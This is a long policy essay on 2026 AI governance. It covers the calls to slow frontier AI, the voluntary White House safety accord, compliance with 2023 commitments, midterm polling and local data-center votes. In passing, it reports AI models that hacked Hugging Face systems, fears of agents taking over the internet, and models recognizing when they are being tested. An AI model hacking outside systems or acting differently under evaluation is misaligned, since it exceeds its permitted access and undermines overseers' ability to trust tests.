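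Within four days of Coxon's post, the heads of three competing companies agreed that AI should advance more slowly. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he was convinced partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

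Coxon's warning was not among these reasons. Amodei had already signed the July letter, and by September 6 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was publicly hoping for voluntary slowdowns (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). The post may have led Amodei to publish sooner, but a detailed plan with new commitments probably took more than four days to prepare.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which Amodei wanted governments to require of other frontier developers.

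Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. On November 16, OpenAI announced that four outside organizations were beginning assessments (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). A public statement by one company's chief seems to have changed a rival's behavior without any law. Admitting evaluators also addresses an obstacle to joint restraint, since a company that can't see inside its rival has to assume the worst. But admitting evaluators is easier for a company than slowing down, and the company can stop admitting them if no law requires it to continue.

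Altman was much vaguer about speed. He said that pacing did not mean stopping, and that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Only the companies know how fast they could go, so outsiders cannot check whether they are holding back. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, warned that pacing would not limit the long-term risk enough, because models increasingly recognize when people are testing them.

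David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, told Amodei and Altman to slow down without asking anyone's permission. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was a bid to control regulation "or an election-season psyop" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*). Trump spoke of a conspiracy against AI.

The idea of an election stunt fits the evidence poorly. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to the police before anyone at OpenAI could have planned a campaign around it. Coxon gave up money and attacked both companies, and similar warnings go back to 2023, when no election was near. The charge that the chiefs acted out of self-interest is more serious. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The leading company gains if everyone slows down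 together, and rules its own chief helped design might suit it particularly well.

Sacks was right that each company could slow down alone. Amodei answered that a joint slowdown needs the government's help, partly because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. American antitrust law generally bars competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, so companies that made the pact Sacks suggested could end up in court. But that doesn't excuse a company from doing what it can by itself. In November, two months after Amodei called for slower progress, Anthropic released its record-setting Claude Fable 5.2.

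## The White House accord and other voluntary promises

Amodei had said AI companies needed the government's help to slow down together. President Trump answered on September 14, 2026, by calling the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax". On September 29, he hosted the companies' leaders for lunch at the White House and signed a one-page safety accord with six of them.

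The accord leaves the companies to police themselves. It came when much of the public was alarmed and the president opposed a new law, so it gives some idea of what a warning can achieve without legislation. The White House had collected similar promises in 2023, and researchers have since checked how well companies kept them.

### From hoax to accord

Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Trump grouped fears about AI with the Russia investigation and climate change. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Basu thinks Trump sees the AI boom as his own achievement and took the warnings as an attempt to deny him his place in history. The next day, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the industry's warnings were running into "political intransigence in Washington".

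Trump does not seem to have changed his mind about the danger after that, but he was now willing to ask the companies for a promise. On September 29, the day of the accord, he vowed not to "stifle" AI. The White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) that he had also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

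Reporters have offered two main explanations for the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, also points to the developers' calls for pacing. These are the reporters' judgments, not the White House's explanations.

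The accord's wording supports the first explanation. Companies must ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which is what OpenAI's models had done to Hugging Face. However, that incident had been public for ten weeks, while the company chiefs had been calling for slower progress for less than three weeks. The timing suggests their calls mattered too, although the companies also disclosed more incidents in September.

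The coming election may have played a part. Trump's approval had fallen to record lows, and 74% of Americans lacked trust in AI executives, according to a poll cited by Basu (2026) in *Trump, Big AI go all-in together*. Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic Congress. These pressures suggest that both sides wanted to show they were acting. The accord let Trump do so without supporting a law or admitting that the people he had accused of a hoax were right. His adviser David Sacks had told Amodei and Altman that month to restrain themselves without asking anyone's permission, and the accord resembles that approach.

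### What the companies signed

The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The six companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the lunch, but Amazon did not sign.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the four commitments. First, each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. Second, an internal team will check that these controls work and fix any problems. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board will receive reports from the internal team and the outside auditor or evaluator.

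Trump called the agreement "morally binding". When a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." The White House announced no way to enforce the agreement, as Duball notes, and none of the four commitments requires a company to slow down.

The accord has layers of internal checks, outside audits and board oversight similar to those at large banks and other public companies, but it lacks the legal penalties that help enforce the companies' financial audits. After the accounting fraud at Enron, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect auditors, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison.

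It also gives the auditor the narrow task of assessing whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If it installs a weak filter that works as designed, the auditor could honestly give the company a good report.

The second and fourth commitments may still help when executives dismiss safety warnings from their own employees. On the day of the lunch, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had done this months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard from those employees directly might have acted, if its members were willing to overrule the chief executive.

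### The bill that one senator stopped

While the executives were at the White House, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a binding alternative, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). He asked for unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate and vote but fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected.

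Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes the bill and the argument on the Senate floor. The bill and the accord have similar aims but would work very differently.

| | The accord | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the standards** | Each company | An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |
| **Who examines models** | An auditor that the company hires | The board, at least 45 days before release |
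| **Who hears about problems** | A committee of the company's own board | The government, within 30 days, or 72 hours if national security is in imminent danger |
| **Force** | "Morally binding" | Enforceable standards |

Cruz said he shared the safety concerns but that the bill gave the Commerce Department and the new board too much authority. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and a federal law that also dealt with the growing number of different state laws. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democratic co-sponsor, asked whether companies approaching the biggest share sales in history would choose to regulate themselves instead of maximizing profit.

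The bill probably would not have become law even without Cruz's objection. The House would also have had to pass it, and Speaker Mike Johnson did not commit to any legislation that day. Trump also opposed federal legislation. But Senate passage would have shown that no senator was prepared to stop mandatory reviews, which would have put pressure on Johnson.

Another attempt ran into trouble in mid-September, when Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, failed to win unanimous consent for an "AI Emergency Button Act" (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on another bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would override state AI laws,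 make AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care, and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

The bipartisan talks had already stalled by the morning of the accord. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar, the Democrat he was negotiating with, told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that no committee would act before the election. The accord therefore did not cause the stalemate, but it gave Congress an excuse not to resolve it. When reporters asked about regulation after the lunch, Johnson praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its internal and external reviews.

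### Dates, but no penalties

Five days after the accord, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On December 3 the White House published the first deadlines, which the task force had agreed on with the six companies. The six now included SpaceX in place of xAI, which it owns.

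| Commitment in the accord | What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | December 31, 2026 |
| | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire one | December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | January 31, 2027 |

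The September text contained no dates, so this is progress. But the promises remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on December 31 and give it little to do until summer. The companies need only "aim" to hold the board meeting.

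Before they signed the accord, Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI's evaluators started work in November. If those two companies have auditors by the December 31 deadline, the accord will deserve little credit. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are a better test of the accord, because their chiefs made no such promise in the September exchange between Amodei and Altman. If all four hire auditors with real access by the deadline, the accord will probably have had some effect.

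The government also has its own testers, at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center is supposed to be independent, and the arrangement raised concerns that it would not stay that way. The request does not show that anyone has altered a test result. But a tester who finds a dangerous fault may have to delay a product that the president regards as part of his legacy, and delaying it is harder if his staff hear about the fault first. Since the companies choose and pay their own auditors, an independent government tester would be an especially useful check on the accord.

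### How companies kept their 2023 promises

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, and report publicly on what the models could and could not do.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) first had to decide what counted as success, because the commitments did not define it. They broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program for detecting insider threats. They then looked for evidence in material each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every answer and agreed on about 76%,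 and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. Five of the six companies in the 2026 accord were among the 16. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Meta 67% and Nvidia 50%, so with OpenAI they averaged 71%. The sixth, xAI, had not signed the 2023 commitments.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, with an average of 17%. Eleven companies had published no evidence that met the criteria. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Companies also scored poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34%.

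Some of the worst results were in areas that the 2026 accord also covers. In 2023 the companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams, which deal with misuse and other harms. Only Google and the startup Inflection showed that they had done so; OpenAI, which had the best overall score, did not. The accord's second commitment is likewise to "empower" an internal team. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their tests covered all the types of risk named in 2023, and only they had a suitable agreement to share information with the government.

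By contrast, every company reported on its models' capabilities, which is also a way to advertise them. The commitment to mark AI-generated images and audio scored highest, at 92%, but many companies got full marks because they made no models that generate either. The eight that did averaged 84%.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. A company may guard its model weights well but not describe its defenses, since doing so could help a thief. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta received credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

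The larger problem is that nobody knows what the companies would have done without the promises. Wang and colleagues found that the companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, while the September group scored 45%. They suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fit the commitments better. If so, a high score may mainly show that a company promised to do what it was already doing.

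After a 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, American chemical companies adopted a voluntary code called Responsible Care. In a 2000 study, the management researchers Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other chemical companies. Members did not cut their pollution faster than non-members, and seem to have improved more slowly. The program had no explicit penalties at the time. The researchers could compare the companies because a 1986 law required factories to report the toxic chemicals they released. No federal law requires comparable reports from AI companies, so a similar study of the accord would depend on what the companies choose to publish.

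### The Seoul deadline

A second set of promises, made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, was easier to check. Sixteen companies, including xAI, agreed to publish safety policies before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each policy was to describe the severe risks the company would consider intolerable. The companies also promised that, in extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. Four more companies joined later.

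METR, an American organization that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published policies in 2025. The promise probably made Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publish sooner, because all three released their policies in the last days before the Paris summit, and companies following their own schedules would be unlikely to finish in the same week. xAI published only a draft by the deadline and did not finish its policy until August.

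Companies can publish a policy much more easily than they can follow it. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a report on the model's safety tests. Sixty British legislators later accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise, which Google denied. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitment to pause is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to stop in extreme cases. Anthropic faced no legal penalty. OpenAI's August pause is better evidence that a voluntary policy can restrain a company, though the Hugging Face incident had given OpenAI another reason to stop.

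### Are the promises worth having?

The best argument for the accord is speed. Trump went from ridicule to a signed text in 15 days, while the EU took more than three years to turn its first draft of the AI Act into law. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and use the same approach in several countries. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord in many ways a positive step toward a standard for self-regulation, though it leaves some questions unanswered.

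Speed is less of an advantage if the companies promise only what they already do, so the accord's supporters have to rely on what might follow. Amodei and Meta's chief, Mark Zuckerberg, both called it a start, and its text includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Government rules have followed voluntary promises before. The biologists' promises at Asilomar became conditions for federal funding within 16 months, and Biden issued his executive order on AI three months after the first companies made their 2023 commitments. When Trump revoked the order, the voluntary commitments remained, which suggests that promises sometimes last longer than rules that one president can cancel.

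A public promise also gives critics something specific to cite. Occasionally it helps them legally too, because the FTC can treat a company's broken promise to consumers as deception. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the settlement that followed. Such a case would be harder to bring over the accord, since lawyers could argue for years about what "robust" controls are. The companies' December deadlines are easier to check. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with harmful uses of AI, and Duball notes that he left out the FTC.

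Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks. The record supports him on the race. A small penalty was enough to slow both labs in the two-lab example, but the accord has no penalties. The auditors report to each company's own board, so a company may not learn whether its rivals are being careful.

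It is harder to judge whether promises also make a law less likely. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company seem to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. Sacks declared after the lunch that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, as if the matter were closed. But Schatz and Warner insisted on a law that day as strongly as before, and Hawley, a Republican, called for mandatory testing in the *Washington Post*. The accord seems to have reassured mainly people who already opposed regulation.

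Warner said two days later that he would keep pushing his bill, but he expected Congress to be away until after the November 3 election.

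## Voters, and residents who oppose data centers

On November 3, 2026, Americans elected a new Congress, and voters in dozens of towns and counties decided whether companies could build data centers nearby. Unlike the signers of an open letter, voters can remove a legislator, and in many places they can overturn a council's decision to let a developer build. Whether they use these powers against AI depends on how much AI matters to them compared with everything else on the ballot.

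### Widespread worry, low priority

Hashim and colleagues reported a mid-September Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". Among both Trump and Harris voters, 17% called this "almost certain to happen". The title *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) is stronger than the poll supports, since people see a moderate risk in many things that don't terrify them.

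In another September poll, 60% wanted the United States to put safety first and slow AI down, "even if that means China gets ahead of us". Hashim and colleagues don't name the pollster, but the question is a tougher test of support than most because it mentions a downside. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI without stopping it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. By early October, most voters were telling Reuters/Ipsos that neither Trump's administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

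Yet AI ranked only 22nd among voters' most important issues, about the same as crime, according to the pollster David Shor. Promising to regulate AI was therefore popular, but would win a candidate few votes by itself.

### What the September warnings moved

Jacob Coxon's resignation post and the company chiefs' call for pacing both came in the second week of September. Nobody seems to have asked the same people the same question before and after, but two separate polls allow a rough comparison. In February, 63% of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. In October, 64% told AP-NORC, a polling partnership that includes the Associated Press, that it was developing "too fast", according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The polls differ in wording and sample, so comparing them could miss a shift of a few points. Still,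 nearly two-thirds of Americans apparently held this view months before Coxon resigned.

The warnings may have deepened people's worry more than they spread it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) takes its headline from a poll done for The Economist on September 18–21. In that poll, 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

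A partisan gap has also opened over whether AI could end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. These figures span three years of news, so they don't isolate the effect of September's events. They suggest that AI is starting to divide Americans by party, as climate change did, and Trump's talk of a hoax may widen the gap. But equal shares of Trump and Harris voters expect doom, which is a reason to be cautious about that conclusion.

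According to Lichtenberg, separate tracking by Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup showed that a majority came to oppose data centers in February and March 2026. That was before OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face and about six months before Coxon's post, so neither event can have started the backlash.

### Did AI decide any votes?

Poll results depend heavily on how pollsters ask the question. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) compares several surveys taken around Election Day, and *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) adds one by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm.

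| Pollster | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News | How big a factor were AI and data centers in your vote for Congress? | 56% said crucial or major |
| Associated Press | The same, about AI data centers | About 25% said crucial |
| TrueDot, half the sample | How much did candidates' positions on data centers influence your vote? | 57% said "a lot" or "some" |
| TrueDot, other half | Did those positions influence your vote at all? If so, how much? | 33% said they had an influence |
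| TrueDot | What was the most important issue in your vote? | 3% said data centers |
| Cygnal | What drove your vote? | 1% said AI |

TrueDot randomly assigned people to the two versions of its question, so apart from chance, the 24-point difference comes from the wording. Many people will say an issue mattered at least somewhat if the question assumes it did. OpenAI paid for the survey and presumably liked the lower figures, but random assignment makes the comparison fair regardless of who paid. NBC's 56% also looks smaller next to the 90% who called government corruption a crucial or major factor and the 89% who said the same of the cost of living.

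Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) defends the higher estimates. Almost nobody would have named data centers as their top issue in 2024, so even 3% is a large rise. Someone who opposes a data center because of its effect on power bills may tell a pollster that the cost of living decided their vote. Both points are fair, but they tie opposition to data centers more to anger about prices than to concern about AI.

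Voters wanted action on AI even though it was a low priority for them. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

### Campaign money on both sides

AI-focused super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot coordinate with candidates, had spent $72.3 million by November 6, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Groups that wanted lighter regulation spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that wanted stricter rules spent the other $44.4 million.

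AI companies and their leaders helped to fund both sides, so the larger total for stricter rules doesn't measure public worry. Leading the Future, the largest network opposed to strict rules, received $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman, and $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit whose network supports candidates who favor AI safety rules.

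By Gage's count, Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it chose. In the most expensive, for a Senate seat in South Carolina, Democrat Annie Andrews beat the Republican incumbent, whom she called "Data Center Darline". Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

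The Democratic wave is a simpler explanation. Among the candidates Gage names, every Democrat either network supported won, and every Republican except Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska lost. Public First backed candidates from both parties, and most of its Republicans lost too. In one Florida district, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat a Republican backed by Public First.

Two groups hostile to AI industry money, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, claimed an even better record, with all 11 of their targets losing. That total counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, because both groups targeted him. Of the ten people who lost, nine were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans. The tenth, Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, is a Democrat, so a wave against Republicans can't explain his defeat.

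Groups can also make their records look better by supporting candidates who are sure to win. For example, Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main political network, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) used voting records and public statements to rate members of Congress and classed 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then as AI "boosters". This would be evidence that voters punished boosters only if boosters were less common among the House Republicans who kept their seats. Reason noted, against its own argument, that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. That comparison is also hard to interpret, because campaigns advertise most in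 close races and many Republicans had also turned against data centers by then.

The results could still change how legislators behave. White argues that the crypto groups' influence rests largely on legislators' fear of them, and Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects members of Congress to fear the AI industry's groups less after these losses. For that, legislators only have to believe that the industry's money failed, whatever actually decided the races.

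### A law or an investigation?

Hashim wrote in the newsletter Transformer the morning after the election that AI had decided only some local races and ballot measures, but that the election would still determine what happens to AI. He expects Congress to pass a strong law on the most powerful models in early 2027, including mandatory testing, and thinks Trump might sign it.

The law firm WilmerHale describes AI as slightly more important in the campaign. Its client note, *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), calls AI "a newly prominent issue" on which candidates of both parties campaigned, citing jobs, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. The firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda and more legislation to follow, but its advice is mainly about hearings, document requests and subpoenas. It earns money defending companies in such investigations, so it has a reason to stress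 them.

Even so, investigations are a safer prediction than new laws. The firm counted 256 Democrats in the House and 55 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over five other senators. They would need about 34 more votes in the House and 12 in the Senate to override a presidential veto. A committee can issue a subpoena without the president's signature. Representative Casar could only write letters to Anthropic in September, but from January committees led by his party will be able to demand documents.

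WilmerHale also tells companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. A broken promise may carry no penalty, but an executive may now have to explain it under oath. That could make companies more careful to keep their promises, or lead them to make fewer.

### Asking the public and not listening

Governments also ask the public for their views on AI. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examines three of these consultations. Australia asked in 2023 how to support responsible AI. Colombia asked about its plan for adopting AI ethically and sustainably. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked about AI models whose weights anyone can download.

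Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 (about one for every million people) and Colombia 73. Academics sent 57.5% of Colombia's responses, and individuals sent 36% of Australia's published submissions. The three governments did little to tell ordinary people that they could comment, and Aaronson and Moreno found little sign that officials responded to the comments.

It is hard to tell from published documents whether a comment had any influence. In July 2024 the NTIA recommended against restricting downloadable models for the time being. Many of the anonymous commenters had strongly supported open models, but the agency might have reached the same conclusion without them. Officials also have good reason not to assume that a few hundred volunteers represent a whole country. Still, feeling ignored can affect how people vote. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said that "politicians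 aren't listening" had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited data centers themselves.

### Forty-seven local votes

Residents have more power over a building site. In February 2026, the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of farmland and other rural land for data centers. Residents collected enough signatures to put the decision on the November ballot, and about 80% of voters chose to overturn it. The developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed over the summer.

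Lundry, who built a website to track ballot measures on data centers, counted 47 in ten states. The side that wanted to restrict data centers won 46 of them, with 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. In other counts, which include fewer measures, that side won 40 of 41.

| What the measure did | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Asked residents' opinion, with no legal force | 10 | 81% |
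| Decided on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Banned data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Halted them temporarily | 7 | 74% |
| Banned those above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Set a procedure, without mentioning data centers | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, required large data centers that want a tax break to post a bond first, and 87% supported it. Supporters of restrictions lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. Voters were much more willing to reject a data center than to approve a procedure that might block one.

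These places are not typical, since a measure usually reaches the ballot where people already feel strongly. But opposition is similar nationally. In CBS News's exit poll, 76% of respondents opposed a data center in their own community, as did 62% of Republicans.

Politicians had noticed the opposition before the election. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, had both welcomed the industry but moved to pause or restrict it over the summer. Abbott still lost to a Democrat who promised an immediate moratorium. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans.

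### Why residents object

When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centers, 23% chose higher electricity bills, 15% harm from AI, 15% strain on the power grid and 13% water use. In a University of Houston survey, 76% of Texas voters said they expected a new local data center to raise their electricity bill. A resident quoted by Fortune (2026) said of the cost of new infrastructure, "It doesn't go to the developer." People who live near data centers also complain of noise and air pollution.

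A New Jersey poll by Stockton University helps separate opposition to AI from opposition to living near a data center. Voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. A data center in another state contributes as much to superintelligence as a nearby one, so people who object to AI itself should oppose both. The 25-point gap between national and local opposition must therefore come mostly from local concerns.

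Many people still oppose data centers everywhere, and general unease about AI may also affect how residents see the buildings. In Cygnal's focus groups, participants called them "soulless" places where "nobody actually works", and some suspected that they would expand surveillance. At a *Newsweek* webinar after the election, Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, linked voters' frustration to their long distrust of big technology companies. Mills adds that executives' warnings about jobs and other risks had reinforced public anxiety. The warnings probably added to a campaign that began over power bills.

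A government can lower residents' electricity bills without stopping data center construction. In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator required large new data centers to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. Rules like this could satisfy many residents while AI companies build as much as before. Similarly, making facial recognition more accurate addressed one complaint about it but did not end the surveillance.

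### What the $130 billion counts

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of the year. The value for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026). The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the same three months of 2026. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting one.

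10a Labs, the AI security company behind the tracker, sells the report that lists the individual projects, so few outsiders can check the total. The total is also hard to interpret because it combines delays with cancellations, counting a campus that opens three months late as much as one that is never built. In Data Center Watch's first report, which covered May 2024 to March 2025, delays made up $46 billion of the $64 billion total.

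The values are also the amounts developers announced, often for construction spread over many years. Some developers seek approval in several places for a single campus and may lose little when one town refuses. Projects also stall for other reasons, such as a lack of power or customers, and local opponents may get the credit. The opposition may still be strong, since a rise this steep in a year is unlikely to come from counting problems alone, but $130 billion is an upper estimate of what residents prevented.

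### Slower AI, or a different address

Suppose a company plans ten data center campuses and residents block four. If the company replaces three of those with sites that open a year later, it ends up with nine campuses. The lasting loss is 10%, although reporters could truthfully write that residents had blocked 40% of the planned campuses.

If a data center is refused, a company with more sites than chips can put the chips in another building and lose almost nothing. Refusals hurt a company more when sites with enough power are its scarcest resource. Developers can also go to court, and TechRadar reports that some have already won. Casey Newton warned in Platformer that AI labs can move data centers to other states, other countries "or even into space" (quoted in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms*, 2026).

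Moving a data center project is harder when whole states close to new construction. After the election, the bank Goldman Sachs told investors to expect short-term moratoriums that could affect about 45% of the data center capacity planned in the United States, according to Hashim. A short pause would delay that capacity without canceling it. Analysts cited in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) still expected AI spending to stay strong in 2027.

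AI has advanced faster in 2026 than its earlier trend, but the data centers that residents stopped last winter would not have trained this year's models, because a large campus takes a year or more to build. Any slowdown from stopping them would appear in 2027 or later.

A town's refusal affects only the company that wanted to build there, while competitors with sites elsewhere can continue. The penalty in the two-lab example, by contrast, made both labs slow down. A statewide moratorium is more even than a town's refusal because it stops everyone who wants to build in the state, but it does not apply to companies in China.

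A zoning board also cannot choose what a data center will run. The same building can be used to train a frontier model, answer customers' questions or store a hospital's records. A company short of computing power decides what to cut, and it could limit customers' use before it delays its next model. Residents would then have slowed the use of AI more than the work that Coxon warned about.

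## Lawsuits over companion chatbots

A court can examine one AI product and how it affected one person. Since 2024, families in several American states have sued over companion chatbots, which simulate a friend, a partner or a fictional character. The first suits were against Character.AI, whose app lets people invent a character and talk to it for hours. Researchers had warned about this kind of product years earlier, so we can compare what followed the warnings with what followed the lawsuits.

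### From a warning at Google to a ban on teenagers

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed the technology at Google, which decided in 2021 not to release it. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (Goldman, 2025) quotes allegations that some employees had worried people would "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's words. Part of the quoted concern comes from a paper by the linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru (who had earlier co-written *Gender Shades*) and others. Gebru left Google in December 2020 in a dispute over the paper.

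Shazeer and De Freitas left Google in 2021 and founded Character.AI. The employees' concerns may have helped hold back Google, a large company with a reputation to protect, but they did not stop the two engineers, who wanted to release a chatbot quickly.

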